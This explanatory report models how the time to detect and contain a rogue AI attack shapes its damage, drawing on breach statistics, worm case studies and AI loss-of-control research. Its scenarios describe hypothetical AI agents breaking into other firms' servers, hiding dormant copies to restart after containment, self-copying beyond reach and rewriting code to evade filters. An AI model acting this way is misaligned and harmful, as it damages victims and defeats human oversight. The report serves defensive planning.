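# Time to detection and containment as a driver of damage from a rogue AI attack

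## What is meant by a rogue AI attack, detection and containment

A rogue AI attack is harmful action by an AI system that nobody authorised and that the system's operator does not control at the time. The operator is the organisation that runs the system, and it need not be the victim. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser or a command line) might run on one company's computers and break into another's. The definition excludes a criminal telling a chatbot to write malicious software, because a person gave the order. The system's motive does not matter, so an agent that destroys a stranger's files because it misread its task counts as much as one that is trying to escape supervision.

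Much of the writing on catastrophic AI risk concerns attacks in which AI systems permanently take power from humans. An attack that people manage to stop can also do great harm before it is over. Ryan Greenblatt makes this point in passing in Redwood Research's essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He defines takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power while acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, and he lists the struggle for power as one of the causes. He writes that failed attempts "along the path to takeover could also kill many people", and that the more separate rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would gain from mass death, for instance from a pandemic. Measures that do not prevent takeover in the long run could therefore still save lives.

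Greenblatt does not estimate deaths from failed attempts separately. He includes them in a broader guess that takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people, in expectation, if the AIs' later industrial expansion did not wipe everyone out. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. All his figures assume that some takeover eventually succeeds, so none applies to a world in which humans stop every attempt. They are still a reason to ask how much harm an attack does before it fails.

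### One attack, moment by moment

Computer security teams already divide an incident into stages. In an older guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, since replaced by a new revision (NIST, 2025), the stages ran from detection and analysis through containment and eradication to recovery. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies this sequence to AI systems and adds verification between detection and containment. The table below divides the sequence into slightly finer stages.

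In an invented example, a software company leaves an AI agent to test its products overnight, and the agent comes across a password for a logistics firm's servers.

| Moment | Meaning | In the example | Delay since the previous moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | The first unauthorised action | 02:00: the agent logs in to the logistics firm's server and starts overwriting shipping records | – |
| Detection | Someone able to respond learns that something is wrong | 09:00: a technician at the logistics firm finds records missing | Detection delay: 7 h |
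| Recognition | Responders understand what is attacking and where it runs | 11:30: the two firms trace the logins to the agent and to the cloud machines it runs on | Recognition delay: 2 h 30 min |
| Decision | Someone with authority orders a response | 12:15: the software company's head of security orders a stop to every copy of the agent | Decision delay: 45 min |
| Containment | The attacker can no longer cause new harm | 13:00: the last copy is off, and the logistics firm has disconnected the affected servers | Execution delay: 45 min |
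| Removal | Nothing remains from which the attack could restart | 18:00 the next day: engineers delete a dormant copy of the agent's program from a disconnected server | Removal delay: 29 h |
| Recovery | Repairs are complete and normal service is back | Three weeks after the attack | Recovery delay: nearly three weeks |

The time to containment, T, is measured from onset and is the sum of the delays for detection, recognition, decision and execution, which total 11 hours in the example. It excludes removal and recovery. Residual harm is harm that continues or appears after containment, such as repair costs, lost service or, in a disease outbreak, further infections.

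Detecting a problem is different from recognizing its cause. At 09:00 the technician knows only that records are missing, which could be due to a failing disk, a human intruder or an AI agent. If it is an agent running on another company's machines, she cannot switch it off. She could disconnect her own servers straight away, which would stop new harm to her firm, but the agent could still attack other firms. Containing the whole attack therefore usually requires the operator, or whoever supplies the operator's computers, and can happen well after the first victim is safe.

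Containment is also a weaker condition than removal. Gruetzemacher accepts that a contained AI system may survive, provided that it cannot operate freely, but warns that a hostile one might leave dormant copies on other devices and resume its attack when responders lift the restrictions. The times to detection and containment would then be measured again from this second onset. For the gravest cases, Gruetzemacher considers shutting down power supplies and other critical infrastructure, so the response itself may cause part of the total damage.

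Not every attack passes through all these moments in order. An automatic cut-off can end an attack before anyone notices it. In that case, people made the decision in advance when they set the conditions that trigger the cut-off, so recognition and decision add no delay.

### Which attacks have a time to containment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher bases a framework on the difference between these two outcomes. If regaining control is extremely costly but possible, responders need a plan for containment and recovery. If it is impossible, only measures taken beforehand to prevent the situation can help. An attack has a time to containment,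 T, only if control can be regained, so a calculation that multiplies by T cannot be used otherwise.

Many rogue AI attacks would be far milder than anything in that definition. The agent in the example caused eleven hours of trouble, and two firms stopped it with a few hours' work. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes loss of control from such misbehaviour because loss of control would require much greater capabilities and sophisticated use of them against human oversight. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), uses a broader definition. It includes any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition does not require that control be hard to regain,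 so it also covers dangerous episodes that turn out to be easy to end.

The *International AI Safety Report* sets aside what it calls passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions and gradually lose control themselves. That process is not a rogue AI attack, because it contains no first unauthorised action from which to measure elapsed time.

Whether an attack can be stopped at all may depend on how quickly someone notices it. Somani and colleagues warn that containment measures may be ineffective if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. An hour's delay early in such an attack could cause much more than an hour's worth of damage, because it could make containment impossible.

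### What published figures measure

Most statistics on these delays come from break-ins by human intruders. The firms that publish them use different start and end points for their measurements.

Dwell time is the best known of these measures. *M-Trends 2024*, an annual review by the security firm Mandiant (Kutscher, 2024), defines it as the period an attacker is on a system "from compromise to detection". For the logistics firm, that would be seven hours, which excludes the four hours of response. *Dwell time declining* (2024), by the security vendor Barracuda, uses the term for the whole time the intruder keeps access, which would be about eleven hours in the example. This report uses only Mandiant's definition from here on.

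Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another one. If the agent reached a second server at 02:25, its breakout time was 25 minutes, close to the average of 29 minutes that CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives for criminal intrusions in 2025. Breakout time shows how long defenders have before an intrusion spreads, but not when they noticed it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 22 seconds for a different interval, the time between one criminal group's break-in and the hand-over of access to a second group.

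Security teams also track mean time to detect (or "identify") and mean time to contain. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), a survey of 600 breached organisations, found means of 181 days to identify a breach and 60 more to contain it, 241 in total. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), an article on the next edition, gives 183 and 64 days, 247 in total. "Time to contain" covers only the period after detection, about a quarter of the total, so T corresponds to the full 247 days.

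Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025 was 14 days, while IBM's mean time to identify a breach was 183 days in the 2026 edition of its report. Both figures measure the time from the start of an incident to its detection, but they use different averages and different cases, so the gap should not be read as a disagreement about how fast defenders are. A minority of very long intrusions raises a mean but barely changes a median. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) is also based on targeted attacks that the firm's own consultants investigated, whereas IBM's surveys include breaches with no attacker. Human error and IT failure accounted for 49% of the breaches in IBM's surveys in 2025.

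Sometimes nobody can establish the onset of an attack, so any delay counted from it is partly a guess. Mandiant describes intrusions with a hidden access program called Brickstorm that went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Organisations typically keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in was gone by the time anyone looked.

### Damage as rate times time

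The simplest estimate of an attack's damage is the damage rate multiplied by the time to containment, or r × T. The damage rate, r, is the harm done per unit of time while the attack runs, measured in money, machines or lives. If the agent in the example destroys $10,000 worth of records an hour, it destroys $110,000 worth in eleven hours. This assumes a steady rate. An attack that spreads from machine to machine speeds up, so estimating its damage also requires its doubling time, the time it takes to double in size. The estimate also leaves out residual harm, which can be considerable. In IBM's 2025 survey, 65% of the organisations had not fully recovered from their breach.

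People already reason this way about ordinary breaches. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, or $1,100 an hour, without giving the number of hours. Dividing the total by the hourly figure gives about 4,500 hours, or 189 days, which is close to the 183 days that the average breach took to detect. Spread over the 247 days to containment, the cost is about $840 an hour. Neither hourly figure is a true damage rate, because the $4.99 million includes fines and lost customers, and much of that cost may arise after the attacker has gone.

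Calling time to detection and containment the "main driver" of damage can mean two things. It can mean that shortening this time would reduce damage more than any other change defenders could make. It can also mean that some attacks do far more damage than others mainly because they last longer.

Either can be true without the other. If ten attacks all lasted exactly eleven hours and did damage at rates from $1,000 to $1 million an hour, time would explain none of the differences in damage among them, yet halving T would halve the damage in every one. Halving the rate, perhaps by giving agents fewer permissions, would do the same, so the better remedy would depend on how far each quantity could be reduced and with what drawbacks. If ten attacks instead had identical rates but lasted anywhere from a minute to a year, time would explain all the differences. But if the long ones lasted because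 nobody had any means of detecting them, a plan to respond faster might achieve very little.

The two claims are easy to confuse in real data. According to SecureWorld, breaches that organisations contained within 200 days cost $4.32 million on average in the 2026 survey, and those that took longer cost $5.65 million, 31% more. SecureWorld attributes the gap almost entirely to speed, but a sprawling computer system could make a breach both slower to contain and more expensive. In IBM's 2025 data, breaches of data spread across several types of environment took 276 days to identify and contain and cost $5.05 million, compared with 217 days and $4.01 million for data kept on the organisation's own premises. The gap between fast and slow breaches is therefore weak evidence of how much a faster response would save. The 2026 survey also found a wider gap by location, with breaches in the United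 States costing $11.5 million on average, more than twice the global figure.

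## How damage depends on time: the equation and its variants

The estimate r × T treats the damage rate as one fixed number. In most attacks the rate changes as the attack goes on, so the general formula adds up the harm of every moment between onset and containment:

D(T) = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt + R

D is the total damage, r(t) is the damage rate t hours after onset, and R is the residual harm. The integral is the area under the curve of r(t), which is r × T when the curve is flat. *Assessing the risk of advanced persistent threats* (2017) models long, stealthy intrusions with an equation of the same form, in which the damage rate is a weighted sum over the organisation's machines. It includes a theorem that risk increases with the attack's duration. The same holds for any damage rate that never drops below zero, since extra time can only add area. How much an extra hour adds depends on the shape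 of r(t).

### Four shapes of attack

At a constant rate, every hour adds the same amount of damage, so halving T halves the total. An agent that works through a list of servers one at a time would do damage like this, as would a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that spreads badly. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes the first version of the Code Red worm, from July 2001. Because of a bug, its copies all tried the same sequences of internet addresses, so the number of compromised machines grew only linearly.

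The second version fixed the bug, and each compromised machine could now find fresh victims. Growth of this kind is exponential at first. The damage rate is r(t) = r₀e^(gt), where r₀ is the starting rate and g the growth rate, and the doubling time is ln 2/g, or about 0.69/g. Integrating from onset to containment gives

D(T) = (r₀/g)(e^(gT) − 1)

Halving T reduces damage by a factor of D(T)/D(T/2), which equals 1 + e^(gT/2) because e^(gT) − 1 = (e^(gT/2) − 1)(e^(gT/2) + 1). An attack that doubles every hour for eleven hours therefore does about 46 times as much damage as one that responders stop after five and a half hours, and it does half of its damage in the last hour.

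Exponential growth slows when targets run out. Staniford and colleagues write a for the share of vulnerable machines already compromised and K for the number of machines that one infected machine can find and compromise per hour at the start. Each infected machine keeps searching at random, but only the fraction 1 − a of the vulnerable machines it finds are still clean, so

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

The solution is the S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly exponential at first and flattens as a approaches 1. Staniford and colleagues fitted it to the second version of Code Red with K at about 1.8. The number of infected machines had stopped rising a few hours before the worm switched itself off, so stopping it during those hours would have prevented few new infections.

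The cost of such an attack also depends on whether each machine suffers once or goes on suffering. If the attack wipes each machine once, total damage follows the S-curve, D(T) = L[a(T) − a(0)], where L is the value of everything within reach, and further delay eventually costs nothing. If every compromised machine keeps losing money by the hour, only the damage rate levels off, at some maximum r_max, and

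D(T) = (r_max/g) ln[1 + (r₀/r_max)(e^(gT) − 1)]

After the levelling-off, this attack does damage at a constant rate, and each hour of delay costs as much as the one before.

*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) proposes another S-curve, for use when there is no data on how a breach's costs build up over time: C(t) = b·exp(−α/t²), where b is the maximum cost and α sets how quickly the total approaches it. Its justification is that costs grow more slowly once an attacker has few objectives left. Halving the time t quadruples α/t², which raises the fraction of the maximum to the fourth power. A breach that has reached 95% of its maximum cost would have reached 81% in half the time, so halving the time reduces the cost by only 14%. For a breach that has reached 50%, the reduction is 88%.

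Finally, a rogue AI may do most of its damage at the start, for example by deleting a company's main database in the first few minutes and then finding little else of value. The rate of damage then falls as r(t) = r₀e^(−kt), and the exponential formula still applies with −k in place of g. Halving T divides the damage by 1 + e^(−kT/2), which is barely more than 1 when the rate falls quickly.

The table applies these formulas to invented attacks that all begin by causing $10,000 of damage an hour and leave no residual harm. Where the damage rate grows, it would double every hour if there were no ceiling. In the last row, the rate halves every hour.

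| Shape of attack | Damage if T = 11 h | Damage if T = 5.5 h | Saved by halving T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | $110,000 | $55,000 | 50% |
| Exponential growth | $29.5 million | $638,000 | 98% |
| Growth until the rate levels off at $100,000 an hour | $768,000 | $244,000 | 68% |
| Growth until targets run out, $1 million within reach | $954,000 | $387,000 | 59% |
| Growth until targets run out, $100,000 within reach | $82,000 | $73,000 | 11% |
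| Damage concentrated at the start | $14,400 | $14,100 | 2% |

The two attacks that run out of targets differ only in how much they can reach. The one that can reach $100,000 worth of targets has done about nine-tenths of its possible damage after five and a half hours, so containing it after that prevents little further damage.

The damage rate need not be proportional to the number of compromised machines, so that number alone does not determine the shape of r(t). *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics* (2015) assumes that each additional infected machine adds no more damage than the one before. If the damage rate grew with the square root of the number of machines, and that number doubled every hour, the damage rate would double every two hours. Halving the length of an eleven-hour attack would then divide the total damage by about 8, instead of by about 46 if the damage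 rate were proportional to the number of machines.

Damage can also stay low at first. *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species* combines logistic population growth with the costs of five mammals introduced to Japan. For three of them, including the small Indian mongoose, costs stayed minimal until the population passed a threshold density and then rose steeply. An attack with such a threshold would do almost no harm if responders contained it before that point, but a great deal if they contained it soon after.

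### Residual harm and the cost of responding

If residual harm is a fixed sum, it weakens the link between time and damage. For example, if the constant-rate attack also leads to $100,000 in legal fees, halving T reduces the total from $210,000 to $155,000, which saves 26% instead of 50%. If residual harm is proportional to the damage already done, as repair costs may be, halving T still saves 50%.

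Ending the integral when a response begins would also undercount the damage, because attacks can continue after that. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) presents a model for insurers in which response measures take effect at a set time. After that time, new vulnerabilities no longer trigger attacks and the attacks that occur are less critical, but they do not stop.

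Responding also costs money. *The damage inflicted by a computer virus* (2017) simulated outbreaks on several kinds of network and counted both the losses from the virus and the cost of developing an antivirus program. Total damage first fell as the response became slower, because a hurried response cost more than it saved, and rose only once the delay passed a threshold. In the formula above, if a faster response costs more, the best T is the point where removing another hour would cost as much as the damage it prevents. This tradeoff can matter for a slow attack, though it may matter little for one that doubles every hour.

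If responders have shut down infrastructure to contain a rogue AI, the shutdown keeps causing damage after containment. Gruetzemacher expects a strong temptation to restore service while the AI stays hidden, so responders would have to choose between a longer outage, which adds to R, and the risk of a second onset.

### When the time to containment is uncertain

Before an attack, nobody knows T, so an estimate of expected damage has to average over the possibilities. Damage at hour t occurs only if the attack is still running then, so, leaving residual harm aside,

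E[D] = ∫₀^∞ r(t) · P(T > t) dt

At a constant rate r, the expected loss is r times the mean of T, whatever the distribution of T. It doesn't depend on the median, so a security team that contains half the attacks it faces within an hour may still have a very high expected loss if a few attacks run for months.

*When to Invest in Security?* (2017) found 258 recorded containment times in a collection of security incidents. About 22% were under a day, the reported mean was 10.5 days, and one entry was ten years. The reported mean must exclude the ten-year entry, because that entry alone would add 14 days to the mean of 258 cases. Including it raises the mean to about 25 days, and if every incident did damage at the same constant rate, this one would account for more than half of all the damage. Many records give a containment time shorter than the time to discovery, which should be impossible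 if both are measured from the first compromise, so some entries probably cover only the response.

Growth makes the long cases matter even more. Suppose that responders have the same chance of containing an attack in every hour that it runs. T then has an exponential distribution with rate λ, a mean of 1/λ and a median of 0.69/λ, and P(T > t) is e^(−λt). For an attack that grows at rate g, the expected damage is

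E[D] = ∫₀^∞ r₀e^(gt) · e^(−λt) dt = r₀/(λ − g), provided that g < λ

Put differently, expected damage is finite only if the attack's hourly damage takes longer to double than the median time to containment. With a mean T of 11 hours, the median is 7.6 hours. An attack that starts at $10,000 of damage an hour and doubles that rate every 10 hours does $100,000 of damage if it lasts the median time and $165,000 if it lasts the mean time. Its expected damage is $463,000, because the few attacks that run for days do so much damage. If the rate doubles every 8 hours instead, the expected damage is $2.3 million.

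When g is equal to or greater than λ, the integral has no finite value. The chance that the attack is still running shrinks each hour, but the damage rate grows at least as fast. The distribution of damage shows the same thing. Damage exceeds x only if T exceeds the time needed to reach x, which gives

P(D > x) = (1 + gx/r₀)^(−λ/g)

For large x this is a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. The exponent λ/g determines how quickly the tail thins out, and the mean is finite only if λ/g is greater than 1.

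In practice, damage always has a ceiling, because an attack can't destroy more than exists. If damage from the attack that doubles every hour stops abruptly at $1 million, and the mean T is still 11 hours, the expected damage is about $652,000. Halving the mean T cuts that figure by 34%, to $431,000. Halving the ceiling instead, perhaps by giving the agent access to half as many systems, cuts it by 46%, to $354,000. When an attack grows much faster than responders can contain it, limiting what it can reach may reduce damage more than responding twice as fast.

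The mechanism behind this power law is well known outside computer security. *Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics* (2015) traces it to work by Willis and Yule in 1922 on the geographical distribution of plants and animals. The mechanism requires durations to vary. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) explains that a standard model of random growth gives a power law if the stopping times are exponentially distributed, but a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail, if growth always stops after the same amount of time.

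Beare and Toda (2020), in *On the emergence of a power law in the distribution of COVID-19*, used data on both growth and duration for confirmed cases in 2,121 US counties at the end of March 2020. Daily growth averaged 18% and did not depend on how many cases a county already had, while the number of days since the first case varied between counties. From the growth and durations, they calculated a power-law exponent of 0.936. The exponent they measured directly, from the about 6% of counties with the most cases, was 0.930. The mean is infinite when the exponent is 1 or less, but the standard error was 0.081, so the true exponent could be slightly above 1. The durations were not times to containment, so the study supports the mathematics but does not show that attacks by AI systems follow it.

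### The chance that containment never comes

Some attacks may contain a step that nobody can undo, such as an agent copying itself to machines that responders will never find. If the chance of such a step is h in each hour that the attack runs, the chance that it happens before containment is

P(never contained) = 1 − (1 − h)^T ≈ 1 − e^(−hT)

At 1% an hour, the probability is 10.5% for an attack that would otherwise last 11 hours and 5.4% for one that would last half as long. Halving T nearly halves the probability when it is small. The proportional reduction is smaller for long attacks, where going from 200 hours to 100 lowers the probability from 87% to 63%.

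The chance per hour that an attack becomes impossible to stop may rise as the attack spreads, since more copies of an agent have more opportunities. If that chance starts at h₀ and grows at rate g, the probability that it has happened by time T is 1 − exp[−(h₀/g)(e^(gT) − 1)]. Starting from 1% an hour and doubling every hour, the probability is 47% after five and a half hours and almost 100% after eleven. Expected damage must include this probability multiplied by the loss from an attack that nobody can stop. If that loss is large enough, the product will exceed all other expected damage, even for an attack whose ordinary damage all comes in the first minute.

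*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written in a personal capacity by two US Federal Reserve employees, uses the same formula to argue that monitoring cannot help against irreversible events. In its model a catastrophic action, such as a bank transfer that nobody can recall, takes no time, so a system that has to detect the action before reacting cannot intercept it. The chance of catastrophe over an operating period of length T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), where Λ is the rate of such actions. Monitoring and intervention policies do not change this chance. Only measures taken in advance, such as removing the agent's ability to make the transfer, reduce it.

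The conclusion assumes that intervention leaves Λ unchanged. That is reasonable when the first sign of trouble from an agent is the catastrophic act itself. But in a rogue AI attack that has already been running for some hours, cutting off the agent ends the danger of a later irreversible step, so a shorter T helps, though not against a step that comes at onset.

### Detection is only part of T

Faster detection has limited value if the rest of the response stays slow. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, treats the problem as a race. Harm arrives at a random time with rate α, detection comes at a random time with rate γ, and stopping the attack takes a further fixed time m. If both random times are exponential and independent,

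P(harm prevented) = [γ/(α + γ)] · e^(−αm)

The first factor is the chance that detection comes before harm, and the second is the chance that harm does not occur during the remaining delay. In the paper's invented example, harm takes 50 seconds on average, detection 10 seconds and the remaining response 30 seconds. Defenders prevent the harm 46% of the time. Instant detection would raise this only to 55%, whereas removing the 30-second delay would raise it to 83%. The calculation assumes that every completed response works and that harm does not come sooner in cases that are hard to detect.

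A more elaborate split appears in Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposed system for monitoring and regulating AI systems in use. CENTRY would continually rate the risk from an AI system's data, hardware and model, and compare each rating with a budget. Detection occurs when a rating crosses its budget. Regulation then restricts the system until the excess is within a set tolerance, which counts as containment. The paper's theorem on time to containment puts an upper limit on the expected time from onset, measured in monitoring cycles:

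E[time to containment] ≤ Δ/c + E[V]/(αη − ε)

The first term is an upper bound on the detection delay. Δ is the distance between the monitor's estimate of the hidden risk at onset and the new level that risk is moving towards, and c is the minimum amount the estimate moves towards that level per cycle, on average. The second term is an upper bound on the time that regulation takes. V is the excess risk at detection (the sum of the squared amounts by which ratings exceed their budgets), α is the fraction of the excess that regulation removes per cycle, ε is an allowance for disturbances that push the excess back up, and η is the tolerance.

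With invented values of V = 0.04, α = 0.5, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the second term is 10 cycles. If ε rises to 0.004, the term becomes 40 cycles. The limit on regulation time therefore depends heavily on how much stronger regulation is than whatever is driving the risk up. The second term also grows if the alarm sounds only after risk has risen far above its budget, because V is the excess at detection.

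The theorem rests on three assumptions: the expected detection delay has a finite limit of Δ/c, regulation is active and effective from the moment of detection, and αη is greater than ε. A separate theorem derives the limit on the delay, but only for a single lasting shift, whose size the monitor already knows, in a simple linear model with Gaussian noise. Banerjee and Raju call the assumptions strong and say that users must demonstrate them for each application. A rogue AI attack could easily violate the second, because an agent outside its operator's control may not respond to the operator's restrictions.

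The result also applies to the mean, and its guarantee for the worst cases is much weaker. To be 90% sure of containment within a stated time, with the remaining 10% split equally between the two phases, the limit on each phase must be 20 times as long. A related result in the paper limits the total excess risk over the regulation phase, and Banerjee and Raju point out that two systems with the same containment time can expose users to very different amounts of risk.

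### Two exact meanings of "main driver"

To compare the benefit of shortening T with that of other changes, one can use an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. The elasticity of damage with respect to T is

(dD/dT) · (T/D) = r(T) ÷ (D/T)

if residual harm does not depend on T. Without residual harm, this is the damage rate at the moment of containment divided by the average rate over the whole attack. It is 1 at a constant rate, greater than 1 if the attack is doing more damage than its average when it ends, and less than 1 if it has slowed down.

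For exponential growth, the elasticity of damage with respect to T is gT/(1 − e^(−gT)), or 7.6 for the eleven-hour attack in the table. For the attack with damage concentrated at the start, it is 0.004. The elasticity with respect to the starting rate r₀ is 1 in both cases, so time matters much more than the starting rate in the growing attack and much less in the front-loaded one. In the growing attack, the growth rate g matters almost as much as time. Its elasticity is always 1 lower than that of T, or 6.6 here. Halving g reduces the damage from $29.5 million to $1.28 million, about 4% of the original, and halving T reduces it to half that, $638,000.

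An elasticity describes small changes and can mislead about large ones. For the attack with $1 million within reach, the elasticity at eleven hours is only 0.25 because few targets remain, so responding 1% faster would reduce damage by about 0.25%. But halving T would reduce damage by 59%, because it would stop the attack while it is still growing. The elasticity for detection time alone is also smaller than for T as a whole. If detection takes 7 of the 11 hours, as in the earlier logistics firm example, making it 1% faster reduces T by only 0.64%.

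The other meaning is that differences in T explain most of the differences in damage between attacks. At a constant rate, D = rT, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln D = ln r + ln T. The variance, a measure of spread, then splits as follows:

Var(ln D) = Var(ln r) + Var(ln T) + 2 Cov(ln r, ln T)

If r and T are independent, the covariance term is zero, and the share of variance due to time is Var(ln T) divided by Var(ln D). When T is exponentially distributed, Var(ln T) is about 1.64 regardless of the mean. Time then accounts for 77% of the variance in ln D if damage rates typically differ from their middle value by a factor of 2, and 24% if they typically differ by a factor of 10.

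Independence is a strong assumption. An attack that destroys a million dollars' worth of records an hour is likely to attract attention sooner than one that destroys a hundred dollars' worth, which would make r and T negatively correlated. There are also reasons to expect a positive correlation. Nagaraj and Lee use the term "wrong-way risk" for cases in which exposure rises just as review fails. In their example, a group of medical AI agents faces an unfamiliar pattern of illness and handles more high-risk patients just when the clinicians who could overrule the agents are overwhelmed.

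If r and T are correlated, their shares of the variance no longer add up to 100%. For example, if damage rates typically differ by a factor of 10 and the correlation between ln r and ln T is −0.5, time's variance is 41% of the total, the damage rate's is 133%, and the covariance term is −74%. No single number then represents the contribution of time. The same problem arises when the damage rate grows during an attack, even if the starting rate is unrelated to the attack's duration. If r is the average damage rate over an attack that keeps accelerating, longer attacks have higher average rates, so part of the apparent effect of r is really an effect of T.

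## How fast automated attacks do damage

The formulas above depend on the damage rate, r. The best-documented timings of harm at machine speed come from computer worms and faulty programs, which have done damage faster than anyone could react. Investigators have often reconstructed these incidents to the minute. None of the programs was an AI system, but as in a rogue AI attack, one harmful action followed another without waiting for a person, so these cases give some idea of how high r can go and what limits it. Attacks carried out mostly by AI systems are recent, and there is less evidence about their pace.

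### Slammer and NotPetya

The Slammer worm began infecting computers slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had already released a fix. Slammer tried to infect randomly chosen addresses, and *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs its growth from the attempts that reached monitored parts of the internet. In the first minute the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, compared with about every 37 minutes for the Code Red worm of 2001. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all.

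The worm's growth slowed after about three minutes. By then the infected machines were sending more than 55 million probes a second and competing for bandwidth, so each new copy added fewer probes than the one before. Some networks failed under the load. The worm was also running out of machines to infect, as Code Red had.

A logistic curve with the Slammer worm's doubling time of 8.5 seconds, starting from one machine, reaches about 130 machines after one minute and about 14,000 after two. Stopping the worm at one minute instead of two would have spared 99% of the 14,000. Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is quick for people, but Moore, Paxson and colleagues wrote in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the blocking "did nothing to limit the worm's spread". Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could, and even a response within half an hour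 would hardly have helped.

Most of the disruption from the Slammer worm came from the traffic it generated, which overloaded networks for as long as the infected machines kept probing. The worm had no instructions to destroy anything. Even so, airlines cancelled flights, cash machines stopped working, and emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals. The number of infected machines levelled off within minutes, but the disruption continued until someone filtered the traffic or disconnected the machines, so responding faster still reduced the damage.

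Responders were also lucky that Slammer's traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues note that if the worm had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm. They also warn that a worm that stopped transmitting after ten minutes might have taken hours or days to identify, leaving dormant copies on more than 75,000 machines.

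The NotPetya malware, released in June 2017, was designed to be destructive. Several governments attribute it to the Russian military. It entered many companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread through their internal networks and made computers unusable. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 article in *Wired*, it brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds and infected part of a major transport hub in 16 seconds. The article also cites a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage.

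Nobody can turn that total into a single damage rate, because the attack began at a different time at each company and much of the cost came from repairs and lost business in the following weeks. The shipping company Maersk, for example, spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Even a response within one minute would have been too late to save the bank's network. The bank could have lost less if it had divided the network into separate parts, so that the attack could reach less of it.

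### How quickly a defence has to react

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to work out how fast defences would have to react to contain a worm. Their reaction time includes detecting the worm, notifying everyone taking part in the defence and switching on the filters. If the filters stop all further spread, reaction time equals T.

The model is the logistic equation from the previous section, with the growth constant K worked out from how the worm searches:

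K = probe rate × N/2³²

The chance that a random probe finds a vulnerable machine is N/2³², where N is the number of vulnerable machines and 2³² is the number of possible internet addresses. To imitate Code Red, Moore and colleagues set N to 360,000 and the probe rate to 10 a second. At first, each infected machine finds a new victim about every 20 minutes, so the number of infected machines doubles about every 14 minutes. The real Code Red reportedly took 37 minutes to double, so the simulated reaction times are probably shorter than that worm required.

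Chance matters a great deal early on, because a worm that happens to find several victims in its first few minutes stays ahead of the average. After four hours, the simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average but 80% at the 95th percentile. Moore and colleagues therefore ran at least 100 simulations of each defence and judged it by the 95th-percentile result 24 hours after the worm's release.

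The study compared two ways of filtering a worm's traffic. Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, so defenders must block each newly infected machine separately. Content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's characteristic code, so a single warning is enough to stop every copy. If every machine on the internet took part, blacklisting could hold the simulated Code Red worm to 1% of vulnerable machines only with a reaction time under 20 minutes. An infected machine also takes 20 minutes, on average, to find its first victim, so defenders who react faster cut off most machines before they pass the worm on. Content filtering achieved the same result with a reaction time of up to two hours.

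Faster worms leave less time to react. The doubling times in the table are calculated from the formula for K, and the reaction times come from Moore and colleagues.

| Probes per second from each infected machine | Doubling time | Reaction time needed, blacklisting | Reaction time needed, content filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 min | 20 min (to hold infection to 1%) | 2 h (1%) |
| 100 | 83 s | 3 min (10%) | 18 min (10%) |
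| 1,000 | 8 s | – | 2 min (10%) |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 18 minutes as the reaction time needed to hold the middle worm to 1%. But reaction times in this model are inversely proportional to the probe rate, so the two hours in the first row imply about 12 minutes for 1%. The 18-minute figure fits the 10% limit better.

The fastest worm in the table spreads at almost exactly Slammer's speed. Content filtering against it would have to begin within about two minutes, but the people who blocked Slammer took up to an hour. In both lower rows, defenders have 13 to 15 doubling times to begin content filtering, so a worm that doubles ten times as fast leaves them about a tenth of the time. A two-hour response that worked against the slower worm may therefore fail against the faster one.

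Content filtering has this advantage only if every copy of the worm looks alike. Moore and colleagues point out that it would do no better than blacklisting against a worm that changes its code for each victim. An AI agent that wrote new code for each machine could have the same effect, leaving defenders 20 minutes instead of two hours to respond to an attack as fast as the simulated Code Red.

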